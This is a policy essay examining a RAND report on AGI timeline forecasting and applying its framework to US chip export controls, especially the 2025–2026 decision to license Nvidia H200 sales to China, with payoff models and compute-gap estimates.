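Sullivan and Feldman sort the future into possible worlds and ask which policies would suit each one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead sort policies by whether they depend on a forecast. They don't endorse a date for AGI, but they want planners to treat its early arrival like a war over Taiwan, serious enough to prepare for even if it is unlikely.

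Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting. The researchers supplied outlines and direction, then checked and revised the text. They report correcting citations to papers that did not exist, outdated facts, and claims stated more confidently than their sources justified. This drafting method matters more for the factual claims about what AI can do than for the framework's reasoning, which readers can judge for themselves.

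### Whether to plan for early arrival

Sarma and colleagues present a common argument that compares early and late arrival of transformative AI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and the government is unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and countries with more coherent strategies may overtake the United States. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have hired technical staff and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, and both will have been useful in the meantime.

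But money spent on speculative dangers can't be spent on present ones. Hasty regulation favours large companies that can afford to comply, and it can block defensive uses of today's AI. It may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted as a result. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so officials tend to underrate them compared with a vivid catastrophe. The argument for precaution also has no natural limit, since a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any expense.

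The case for planning around early AGI depends on losing little by overpreparing. This is plausible for a testing laboratory but much less so for chip controls, which reduce sales and push the targeted country to make its own chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory and a chip ban are each worth 10 if AGI comes early, but that the laboratory loses 0.1 and the ban loses 5 if it comes late. The laboratory is then worthwhile if the chance of early AGI is above about 1%, while the ban is worthwhile only if that chance is above about 33%. Almost every forecaster should therefore want the laboratory, but their disagreement about timelines matters a great deal for the ban.

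### Policies for any timeline and policies for some

Sarma and colleagues try to avoid choosing a side by looking for measures that are valuable no matter when AGI arrives. For the government, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. Because these measures build institutions and don't depend on one technology, they should keep their value even if AGI comes from a different approach to AI.

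Other policies make sense only on some timelines. For example, aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see how AI affects workers makes sense only if it is not. Officials who adopt such a policy should say which timeline they are assuming and arrange to reconsider as evidence accumulates.

The search for measures that suit every timeline is popular. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought members of Congress together with experts from RAND and elsewhere to discuss "no-regrets" actions on AGI. Another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), favours measures that help avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and keep later options open. It does not present its strategy as a way to win the race to advanced AI or to restrict progress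 towards it, so it offers little guidance on controls meant to slow a rival.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that robust investments "dominate" speculative bets, though probably not in the strict sense, because a bet can do better in the scenario it was made for. They concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI arrives between 2026 and 2029, as the heads of some AI companies forecast. If timelines are short, a ban on chip sales could achieve more than some of the measures meant to suit every timeline, because it can start to limit the running of models within a year.

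### When each kind of policy should begin

Sarma and colleagues also give different timing rules for different kinds of policy.

| Kind of policy | What should prompt action | Timeline to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Evidence that a model has a dangerous capability | The shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Innovation and competitiveness | No particular event, since support should be continuous | None |
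| Help for workers | Visible effects on jobs, wages and productivity | One slow enough to allow a gradual response |

A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if its developer never sells it. The government therefore has to be able to test models before release. Being caught unprepared would be far worse than building the testing facilities too early, so Sarma and colleagues tell security officials to assume a short timeline.

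Research programmes and skilled workforces, by contrast, take years to develop. If a government starts and stops its support whenever forecasts change, it wastes money and may fall behind steadier competitors. Governments can wait for evidence of disruption before helping workers, but legislators need to set up the aid programmes beforehand, and a sudden loss of jobs could overwhelm those programmes.

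### Applying the rules to chip controls

The RAND report never mentions export controls, and it refers to "compute governance" only once, as an example of something government agencies decide. It also leaves out how countries' AI capabilities compare, which chip controls are meant to change. Its timing rules are mainly about domestic preparations, and applying them to chip controls reveals a conflict.

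BIS defends the controls as a security measure. Under the security rule, the chance of early AGI is decisive, so BIS should assume that AGI will arrive soon and restrict chip sales now. But the controls also reduce the American chip industry's revenue, and under the competitiveness rule the government should support that industry whatever the timeline. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, but they don't say which rule should prevail.

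The government has given weight to both considerations. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 partly on the grounds that the rule stifled innovation, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). In November 2026, BIS restricted remote access, although its announcement said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

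Sarma and colleagues justify assuming a short timeline by comparing the harm from being unprepared with the cost of testing facilities. Chip controls have much larger downsides if AGI comes late, so an official would need a separate comparison before putting security first because a security failure would be worse.

The implications of the competitiveness rule are also unclear, because Thompson and Sullivan disagree about whether selling chips to China helps American companies stay ahead, and the rule cannot settle that dispute. It most clearly counts against repeatedly changing policy as forecasts change, whether by tightening controls after every alarming report or loosening them after every reassuring one.

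Even the security rule does not always favour tighter controls. New equipment controls take about five years to work, so an official who assumed that AGI would arrive in 2028 would see no point in them, although they could be valuable if it arrived in 2032. Officials would do better to check each control against several arrival dates than to plan for the earliest one.

Small differences in when AGI arrives matter more for chip controls than for most of the policies RAND considers. Sarma and colleagues write that it makes little operational difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. That may be true for a testing laboratory, but a new chip rule takes about two years to affect newly trained Chinese models, so it would probably take effect too late for 2027 but in time for 2030.

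People's policy preferences depend on what they think AGI would bring as well as when they expect it. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe exercises they ran in which participants advised the US government on an AGI crisis. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes.

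Some of what BIS needs suits any timeline. Staff who understand chips and can trace where they go will be useful whether the government later tightens the controls or lifts them.

### Why RAND distrusts automatic trip wires

Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires, which are policy responses that a government fixes in advance to avoid arguing about forecasts. One example would be a ban on all AI chip sales to China once a model reaches a certain score on a test. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached near-perfect scores on tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy.

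A test result from September 2026 shows how hard it is to specify a threshold. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that requires an AI system to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. Only the second result would have triggered a trip wire set at 80%.

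Yet the failure of earlier milestones to change policy can also be an argument for automatic responses, because if officials ignored those milestones, they may ignore the next ones too. Sarma and colleagues propose a weaker measure, fixing in advance which events should make officials reconsider. Two of their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would call for revising the assumptions behind longer timelines, without dictating a policy.

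For chip controls, such an event could oblige BIS to publish a review by a set date while leaving it free to decide what to change. That would make the evidence harder to ignore without letting one test result determine trade policy. But someone would still have to establish that the event had happened. A project of two 40-hour weeks takes 80 hours, and METR already considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

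### How quickly RAND's evidence dated

Sarma and colleagues offer a table of indicators to watch rather than trip wires, and note where each indicator stood in early 2026. The indicators cover reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on compute, and capabilities that matter for national security. On reasoning, they describe the best models as "well below expert level" on two tests, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath.

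ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier set of puzzles meant to reward reasoning over memory. The claim about it was doubtful from the start, because another chapter of the RAND report gives scores of roughly 85% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as of 20 February 2026. The researchers found outdated facts among the errors in the machine drafts, but it is unclear whether a model or a person made this one.

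The claim about FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was more reasonable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that in January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record on the hardest tier by solving 15 of 48 problems. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On 12 September, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

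| Test | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro, January) | 88% on the revised version (Claude Fable 5, June), and at least one AI solution to every problem by September |

The November score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists four models from Google and Anthropic at 91% to 94%. The score may slightly overstate what the models can do, since *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that the puzzles used for interim rankings have passed through companies' commercial systems and could have leaked. But a leak would not explain the progress in mathematics.

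RAND's evidence on these two tests was therefore out of date in less than a year. Sarma and colleagues had recommended FrontierMath as a test designed to resist saturation far longer than usual. Epoch AI has since introduced a harder test, which Burnham describes in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* as 68 significant problems that were still open in August 2026. No expert had solved these problems, so comparing AI with expert performance on them means little.

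Some expert forecasts in the RAND report may have become outdated just as quickly. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of math problems, by 2040. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved one in 2026. If the proof is correct, it came 14 years before the end of the forecast period.

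These results remove one reason to expect long timelines, but they don't show that AGI is close. Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because a computer can check the answers, and Sarma and colleagues were unsure whether high scores on ARC-AGI-2 reflected better reasoning or only familiarity with the format. An official who relaxed chip controls in early 2026 because models did badly on these tests would have needed to reconsider by September, but tightening controls in September because of the new scores would have relied on equally narrow evidence.

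Test scores are also a poor guide to how far behind China is. In October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, more than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored eight months earlier. But V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 97.5% four days before. The software around the models may explain part of that difference, and V4.1 Flash may not be China's best model. Still, an official could conclude that China was less than a year behind or that it had barely started, depending on whether they looked only at ARC-AGI-2 or only at ARC-AGI-3.

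## The 2025 decision to sell H200 chips to China

In December 2025 the Trump administration faced a kind of choice that RAND's rules don't settle. It decided to allow sales of an older generation of American AI chips to China but withhold the newest. This policy fell between the near-ban the administration had inherited and the sales of current chips that Nvidia had asked for.

The decision also changed the goal of the controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had tried since 2022 to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI. A policy of selling older chips aims only to keep American companies better equipped than Chinese ones. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that the administration planned to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art".

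### The B30A and the H200

Until this decision, the best chip Nvidia could sell in China was the H20, an H200 with most of its processing power removed. In August 2025 President Trump said he might allow a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, with 30% to 50% taken off its performance. The likely product was the B30A. It would have half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In November Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales to China. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 instead, and AMD its equivalent, the MI325X, with 25% going to the US government.

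The comparison below combines that analysis with the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which appeared the day before Trump's announcement. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H200.

| Chip | Processing power (H20 = 1) | Extra cost of matching a B300 training cluster | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1 | Not estimated | Limited sales |
| H200 | Almost 6 | About 50% | Sales allowed in December 2025 |
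| B30A | More than 12 | About 20% | Refused in November 2025 |
| B300 | About twice the B30A | None | Refused |

The extra cost of using H200s matters more than the power of a single chip, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by installing more. Matching one B300 server in training takes about 2.25 H200 servers. By the Institute for Progress's figures, those servers would cost about 23% more than the B300 server, their network connections 125% more and their energy 52% more. Servers make up 71% of the cost of a cluster, networking 19% and energy 10%, so the whole cluster would cost about 45% more, which the institute rounds to 50%. This estimate excludes the 25% charge. If the charge raised server prices by a quarter, the premium would be about 67%, which a government that wants the compute could still afford.

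Nvidia claims a much bigger difference between the generations, with Blackwell systems running models 30 times faster than the H200. The think tank's analysts divide this by 2 because the comparison uses low-precision arithmetic that companies had not yet exploited at scale, by 3.5 because it assumes poorly networked H200s, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. That leaves an advantage of about 1.7 times. The networking adjustment is the most doubtful, since Nvidia no longer seems to sell the equipment needed to link H200s that well. Without it, the analysts expect Blackwell to be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective at running typical large models. Using an older generation is therefore a real handicap for running some models, but a modest one for training.

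### The terms of the licences

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, sets two performance limits just high enough to admit the H200 and the MI325X. It allows case-by-case review of chips below those limits if the exporter meets several conditions. The order must not delay deliveries to American customers or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. Tang and Tran (2026) explain in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the testing requirement also lets the government collect its 25%, because chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their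 way to China and incur a tariff when they enter the United States.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so Alibaba could get a licence to use H200s in Hangzhou more easily than one to use them in Malaysia. This policy reduces the danger Sullivan described, that Chinese companies would use American chips to build data centres around the world, but those companies could still serve foreign customers from China.

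The most important limit is on volume. A company's total shipments of a product to China may not exceed 50% of its total shipments of that product to US customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that this would allow about 890,000 chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate of just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

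The cap limits China's H200s in proportion to America's H200s and doesn't count other American compute. As American buyers move to newer chips, they will order few H200s and the cap will almost stop growing. It therefore works more like a fixed allowance of somewhat under a million chips than a guaranteed ratio of American to Chinese compute.

The conditions on use are harder to enforce, because a laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 before it leaves the United States but cannot check what it is used for afterward. Tang and Tran point out that buyers can move chips after import, that shell companies can hide who benefits, and that China does not clearly separate civilian from military technology.

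### Approvals and deliveries

The best evidence on licences comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868 of them. The approved total is almost exactly the IAPS estimate of the cap. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests that within four months BIS had licensed about as many chips as its rule permitted.

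The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says support the Chinese military. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had reviewed the security risks seriously. The department replied that its rule contains significant security requirements.

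Far fewer chips arrived. Outlook India reports that no H200s had reached Chinese buyers by May. It also reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales came later, in the quarter to 25 October.

Beijing caused much of the gap. Chinese regulators approved imports selectively, told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and reportedly made some buyers also take domestic chips in a 70 to 30 ratio. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld permission for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

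A rough calculation supports these accounts. An H200 reportedly cost $40,000 to $55,000 in 2025. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 44,000 to 60,000 chips, enough for four to six companies to get 10,000 each. The true number could be lower, because the $2.4 billion includes other Hopper products, or higher if Nvidia gave discounts.

| Stage | H200-class chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
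| Approved by BIS | 879,868 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to October 2026, estimated from revenue | About 50,000 |

The decision therefore looks about 18 times as large when measured by its approvals as when measured by that quarter's sales.

### Projections of the compute gap

The Institute for Progress estimated how sales to China would change the ratio between the AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. It measured all chips in B300-equivalents, the number of B300s with the same processing power. Its analysts expected American companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000. They assumed that US buyers would get 75% of the American chips not sold to China and that buyers in partner countries would get the rest.

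Let U be American output, D Chinese domestic output, and S the American chips that reach China by sale or smuggling. If manufacturers can expand production to meet Chinese orders, the assumptions imply

US advantage = 0.75 × U ÷ (D + S)

If production is fixed, every chip sent to China is one fewer for everybody else, and

US advantage = 0.75 × (U − S) ÷ (D + S)

With no sales or smuggling, this is 5.17 million divided by 167,000, or 31. The analysts' nine scenarios for the B30A are as follows.

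| Chips reaching China | US advantage if production expands | US advantage if production is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggled chips only, 4% of planned American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Heavy sales by all American chipmakers | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 to 1 |

The 26% matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45% is based on the assumption that Chinese companies would stockpile chips as they stockpiled foreign chipmaking machines in 2024. The smuggling figure is extrapolated from an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China that year. Smuggling alone cuts the advantage by almost two-thirds, so enforcing a ban better could matter as much as deciding what to license.

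For the H200, the Institute for Progress kept most of this method but assumed that the same Chinese spending would buy only 70% as much compute, that Beijing would contribute up to $15 billion in subsidies, and that some smuggling of Blackwells would continue. The results depend on the precision of the numbers developers use. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are faster but less exact, while the H200 needs at least 8 bits. If developers used 8-bit numbers, the American advantage would be 21 without exports or smuggling, and unlimited H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.3 and 4.0. If they made full use of 4-bit numbers, it would be 49 without exports or smuggling and between 2.1 and 6.7 with unlimited H200 sales.

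Washington limited sales, and Beijing accepted fewer chips than it could have had. The first formula gives a rough estimate for the quantities in the licensing records. One B300 has about 3.8 times the processing power of an H200 by the measure used in the B30A analysis, so the 879,868 approved chips are equivalent to about 232,000 B300s. The table counts the AMD chips as H200s and assumes that production expands, which the BIS conditions are meant to ensure.

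| H200-class chips reaching China | US advantage without smuggling | US advantage with smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 12 |
| 50,000 (roughly one quarter's sales) | 29 | 11 |
| 650,000 (those plus the chips in Hong Kong) | 15 | 8 |
| 879,868 (all approved) | 13 | 8 |
| 3.4 million (all requested) | 5 | 4 |

By this measure, the chips sold so far have hardly changed the balance, but the chips BIS approved would have more than halved the American advantage in the absence of smuggling. With 8-bit numbers, the advantage would fall by about the same proportion, from 21 to about 9. This supports the Carnegie Endowment's view that the most important question is whether the United States sells a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

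The starting ratio of 31 is much less certain than the effect of large sales, because it depends on China's own chip production, which is small and disputed. Estimates of Huawei's 2026 production ranged from SemiAnalysis's 62,000 B300-equivalents to Bloomberg's 160,000. The think tank also relied on reports that only 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips were usable, while the more recent industry estimate for SMIC's AI chips is about 40%. If China makes twice as many chips as the analysts assumed, the advantage without sales or smuggling falls from 31 to about 15. If all 3.4 million requested chips arrived, the same doubling would reduce the advantage only from 5 to 4.

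The ratios also cover only one year's new chips, which makes China look worse off than it was because they leave out chips installed earlier and rented compute. China had bought or smuggled many American chips in earlier years, so the Institute for Progress put the American lead in installed AI supercomputers at only about fivefold in 2025. Chinese companies could also rent a lot of compute abroad until BIS restricted this in November 2026.

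A ratio also doesn't show what a given number of chips can do. In June 2025 Colossus, the data centre complex of Elon Musk's xAI, had 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 newer ones. Tencent's licences alone covered 150,000 chips. A Chinese company with that many could train a very large model even if the United States as a whole had 13 times as much new compute.

The think tank opposes these sales, and its most alarming scenarios assume Chinese purchases far larger than any BIS has approved. But its arithmetic is sound given its assumptions, and the other published estimates of the volume cap lead to a similar conclusion about the rule BIS adopted.

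### Whether sales keep China dependent on American technology

Kessler defended the rule by saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Some advocates of sales wanted to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to a critical account in the Washington Examiner.

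The argument for the sales is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them. Huawei would then lose revenue and the demanding customers who would have helped it find and fix faults in its products. China's own chip industry would grow more slowly, and Washington would keep the power to cut China off later. This argument holds only if H200s sold in China replace Chinese chips. If Huawei sells every chip it can make anyway, the H200s only add to China's compute.

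The Institute for Progress thinks the second description is correct for now. Equipment controls limit Huawei's chip production, and demand in China far exceeds it. Beijing can also guarantee Huawei's sales by restricting foreign chips, as it did when it barred the H20. In that case, American sales can't take away much of Huawei's market.

The think tank itself raises a better version of the dependence argument. Under a complete American ban, Beijing might send Huawei's scarce chips to expert developers such as DeepSeek, who would improve Huawei's software much faster than a government ministry would. Selling H200s would keep those developers on Nvidia's software. The think tank answers that Beijing had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips while DeepSeek still owned Nvidia ones, and that better software will not help much if Huawei cannot make enough chips. This answer is persuasive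 while the shortage lasts. If Chinese factories could meet domestic demand, each H200 sold would begin to displace a Chinese chip and the argument for selling would be stronger, though Beijing would also find it easier to refuse the H200s.

Tang and Tran concluded in February 2026 that the policy did not appear to be changing China's push to replace American technology. They expected H200s to serve as a "temporary bridge" until China could make enough chips itself. Their evidence was mainly Beijing's import conditions and its long-standing strategy of relying less on the United States. They wrote about a month after the rule took effect, before any chips had arrived, so they could judge China's intentions but not how sales would affect its factories.

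Later events support their reading of those intentions. In January David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). In November Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*). If the Chinese government had wanted the chips badly enough to slow its own industry, it would not have left 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. But Chinese opinion is divided. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp that wants to buy the best available chips because it expects Chinese AI to fall well behind otherwise.

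Chinese developers still depend on American chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting their developers trained them on Blackwells, which Nvidia was never allowed to sell in China. Tencent's president said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China". But this dependence developed while the best chips were banned, so the dependence is not evidence that licensed sales are needed to maintain it.

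The deal's safeguards may work against its purpose. Tang and Tran warn that screening and monitoring give a buyer's government security reasons to prefer domestic chips. Conditions that make the sales safer for Washington can therefore shorten how long Chinese companies are willing to depend on Nvidia.

The evidence so far is therefore against the claim that selling H200s slows indigenisation, but the policy has not been fully tested. Too few chips arrived to take many customers from Huawei, and nobody has compared Chinese chipmakers' investment plans with what they would have been without the sales. The halt in shipments could provide some evidence. If an analyst quoted by Tao is right, a long halt will speed up the move to Chinese chips, which should show in Huawei's 2027 orders.

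The same evidence also weakens the argument that strict controls push China to replace American chips sooner. If Beijing will replace them whether or not it can buy them, a ban on the H200 does little to speed up the process, and one of the ban's main long-term drawbacks is smaller than its critics claim. This applies only to decisions made now. The first controls in 2022 may well have made Beijing more determined to replace American chips, and selling H200s four years later would not undo that.

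### The risk if AGI comes early, later or not for decades

The sales are most dangerous if AI timelines are short, because Chinese companies can put the chips to use within a year and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. The deliveries so far have probably done little damage. The chips in Hong Kong are a bigger concern, because they have about as much compute as 158,000 B300s, nearly as much as the Institute for Progress expected China to produce in 2026.

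Those chips have option value for Beijing because it can delay admitting them while it protects Huawei's market, then let them in quickly if AGI seems close. Washington probably could not get them back, although Nvidia might redirect any that it still owns. An official who approved the sales because forecasters expected AGI after 2035 would have little time to correct the mistake if those forecasts moved earlier.

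The projections are more useful for this case than for any other, but they stop at the end of 2026. They leave out chips both countries will make in 2027 and 2028, and they don't estimate how much a given compute advantage would matter if AI were speeding up its own development. An advantage of 13 instead of 31 might deprive the United States of a decisive lead or make no difference.

If AGI arrives between 2029 and 2035, the H200s themselves will matter much less. The Institute for Progress found that developers have used recent chip generations to train frontier models for about four years, so a chip released in 2024 would be used this way until roughly 2028. The greater risk is that the sale sets a precedent. The January rule has fixed performance limits and covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States, so it will become stricter relative to American chips as they improve.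 The administration's reported idea of selling chips 18 months behind the frontier would instead give China access to each new generation after a delay.

If Washington adopted that idea and kept the 50% cap, China would have half the compute that the United States had 18 months earlier, plus whatever it made or smuggled. The Institute for Progress assumed that the installed stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold in 2026. If American compute kept growing that fast, the United States would have about 7 times as much as China got from these sales, but if growth slowed to 20% a year, the ratio would be less than 3. A fixed 18-month delay therefore protects the American lead well only while compute is growing very quickly.

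Continued sales could also help China indirectly. The Carnegie Endowment argues that more chips lead to better AI products, which bring in more revenue for research. Under medium timelines, these gains would have several years to build up. None of the nine scenarios includes them, because each covers a single year.

On long timelines, today's H200s will be obsolete when AGI arrives, and the sales will matter for their effect on China's chip industry. The projections don't capture this effect because they use the same figure for Chinese output, 167,000 B300-equivalents, whether the United States sells China nothing or almost half its chips. That is reasonable for one year, since a new factory takes longer than that to build. Over ten years, it leaves out the main argument for selling, which is that sales could slow Huawei and SMIC. If they did, the United States could be better off in 2040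 for having allowed them, but a table of compute in 2026 would not show that benefit.

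## Selling chips compared with renting out access to them

Once a Chinese company has received an H200, Washington cannot get it back. If the company instead rents time on a chip in Malaysia, the chip's owner can cut off access. Rental therefore looks like a way to earn money from Chinese AI developers now and still be able to stop if AGI seems close. The value of being able to stop depends on whether anyone would cut off access in time, and on what the customers had already done with the chips.

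### What it is worth to wait before selling

Suppose an official can approve a large sale of chips to China now, wait two years and then decide, or rule out the sale for good. The invented payoffs below measure how good each result is for the United States. For simplicity, "long" covers every timeline that is not short.

| Policy | Payoff if the timeline is long | Payoff if the timeline is short |
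|---|---|---|
| Sell now | 3 | −7 |
| Wait two years, then decide | 2 | 0 |
| Never sell | 0 | 0 |

Waiting yields less than selling now on a long timeline because two years of sales are lost. On a short timeline it yields 0, because the example assumes that the official sees AGI coming and refuses the sale. If *p* is the probability of a short timeline, the expected payoffs are

sell now: 3(1 − p) − 7p = 3 − 10p

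wait: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

Selling now beats never selling when *p*, the probability of a short timeline, is below 0.30, but it beats waiting only when *p* is below 0.125. An official who compares the sale only with a permanent ban will approve it at a 20% chance of a short timeline, even though waiting would be better. Never selling is dominated here because waiting is as good on a short timeline and better on a long one.

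Waiting is less attractive if the market disappears in the meantime. If Huawei wins most of the customers within two years, a later sale might yield only 0.5. Selling now then beats waiting if 3 − 10*p* > 0.5 − 0.5*p*, which means *p* is below about 0.26. This is almost the same as the threshold below which selling now beats never selling. For now, Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so a two-year delay would probably reduce the value of a later sale by less than this, though Beijing could still close the market itself.

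Waiting helps only if the official can then act differently on a long timeline than on a short one. If she knows no more after two years than she does today, she has to sell in both cases or refuse in both. Refusing yields 0, the same as refusing at the start. Selling late yields 2 on a long timeline and, if the harm is as great as before, −7 on a short one. Her expected payoff is then 2 − 9p, which is below the 3 − 10p from selling today for any *p* less than 1, because she has lost two years of sales.

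| Policy | Expected payoff at a 20% chance of a short timeline |
|---|---|
| Wait, with clear evidence | 1.6 |
| Sell now | 1.0 |
| Wait, with clear evidence but a lost market | 0.4 |
| Wait, with no evidence, then sell | 0.2 |
| Never sell | 0 |

Real evidence would be somewhere between clear and absent. Suppose the official might be warned if the timeline is short, never gets a false alarm, and sells if she gets no warning. With a 20% probability of a short timeline, waiting is better than selling now only if the chance of a warning in that case is above 57%.

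Two years from December 2026 is also when the short band ends. By then the official would know whether AGI had arrived, but she might not know whether it was a year away. If AGI came in 2029 or 2030, selling at the end of 2028 could be as badly timed as selling today would be on a short timeline. She might have to wait again, and each delay would give Huawei more time to take the market.

Renting out access is a way to earn something while waiting, but the case for it depends heavily on how well cutting off access would work. Suppose renting yields 2.5 on a long timeline and, on a short one, does a fraction *f* of the harm of a sale before access ends. At a 20% chance of a short timeline, its expected payoff is 2 − 1.4*f*. Renting then beats selling if the cut-off would prevent at least 29% of the harm, but it beats waiting only if the cut-off would prevent at least 71%.

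### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until recently, BIS did little to restrict rental. Under its May 2025 guidance, supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a "red flag", meaning exporters should check for possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The new rule requires a licence in two situations.

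| What needs a licence | Where | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" | Anywhere in the world | Capacity used only for commercial recommender systems, if BIS receives a report |
| Advanced chips for any use | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Recipients headquartered in the United States, if the supplier reports monthly |

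Reports differ on the rule's date because it came out in stages. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and most law firms date its release to 16 November, when BIS filed it for public inspection. It took effect on publication, which BIS's website dates to 19 November 2026. Data centres already providing the restricted access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, to get a licence if they want to continue.

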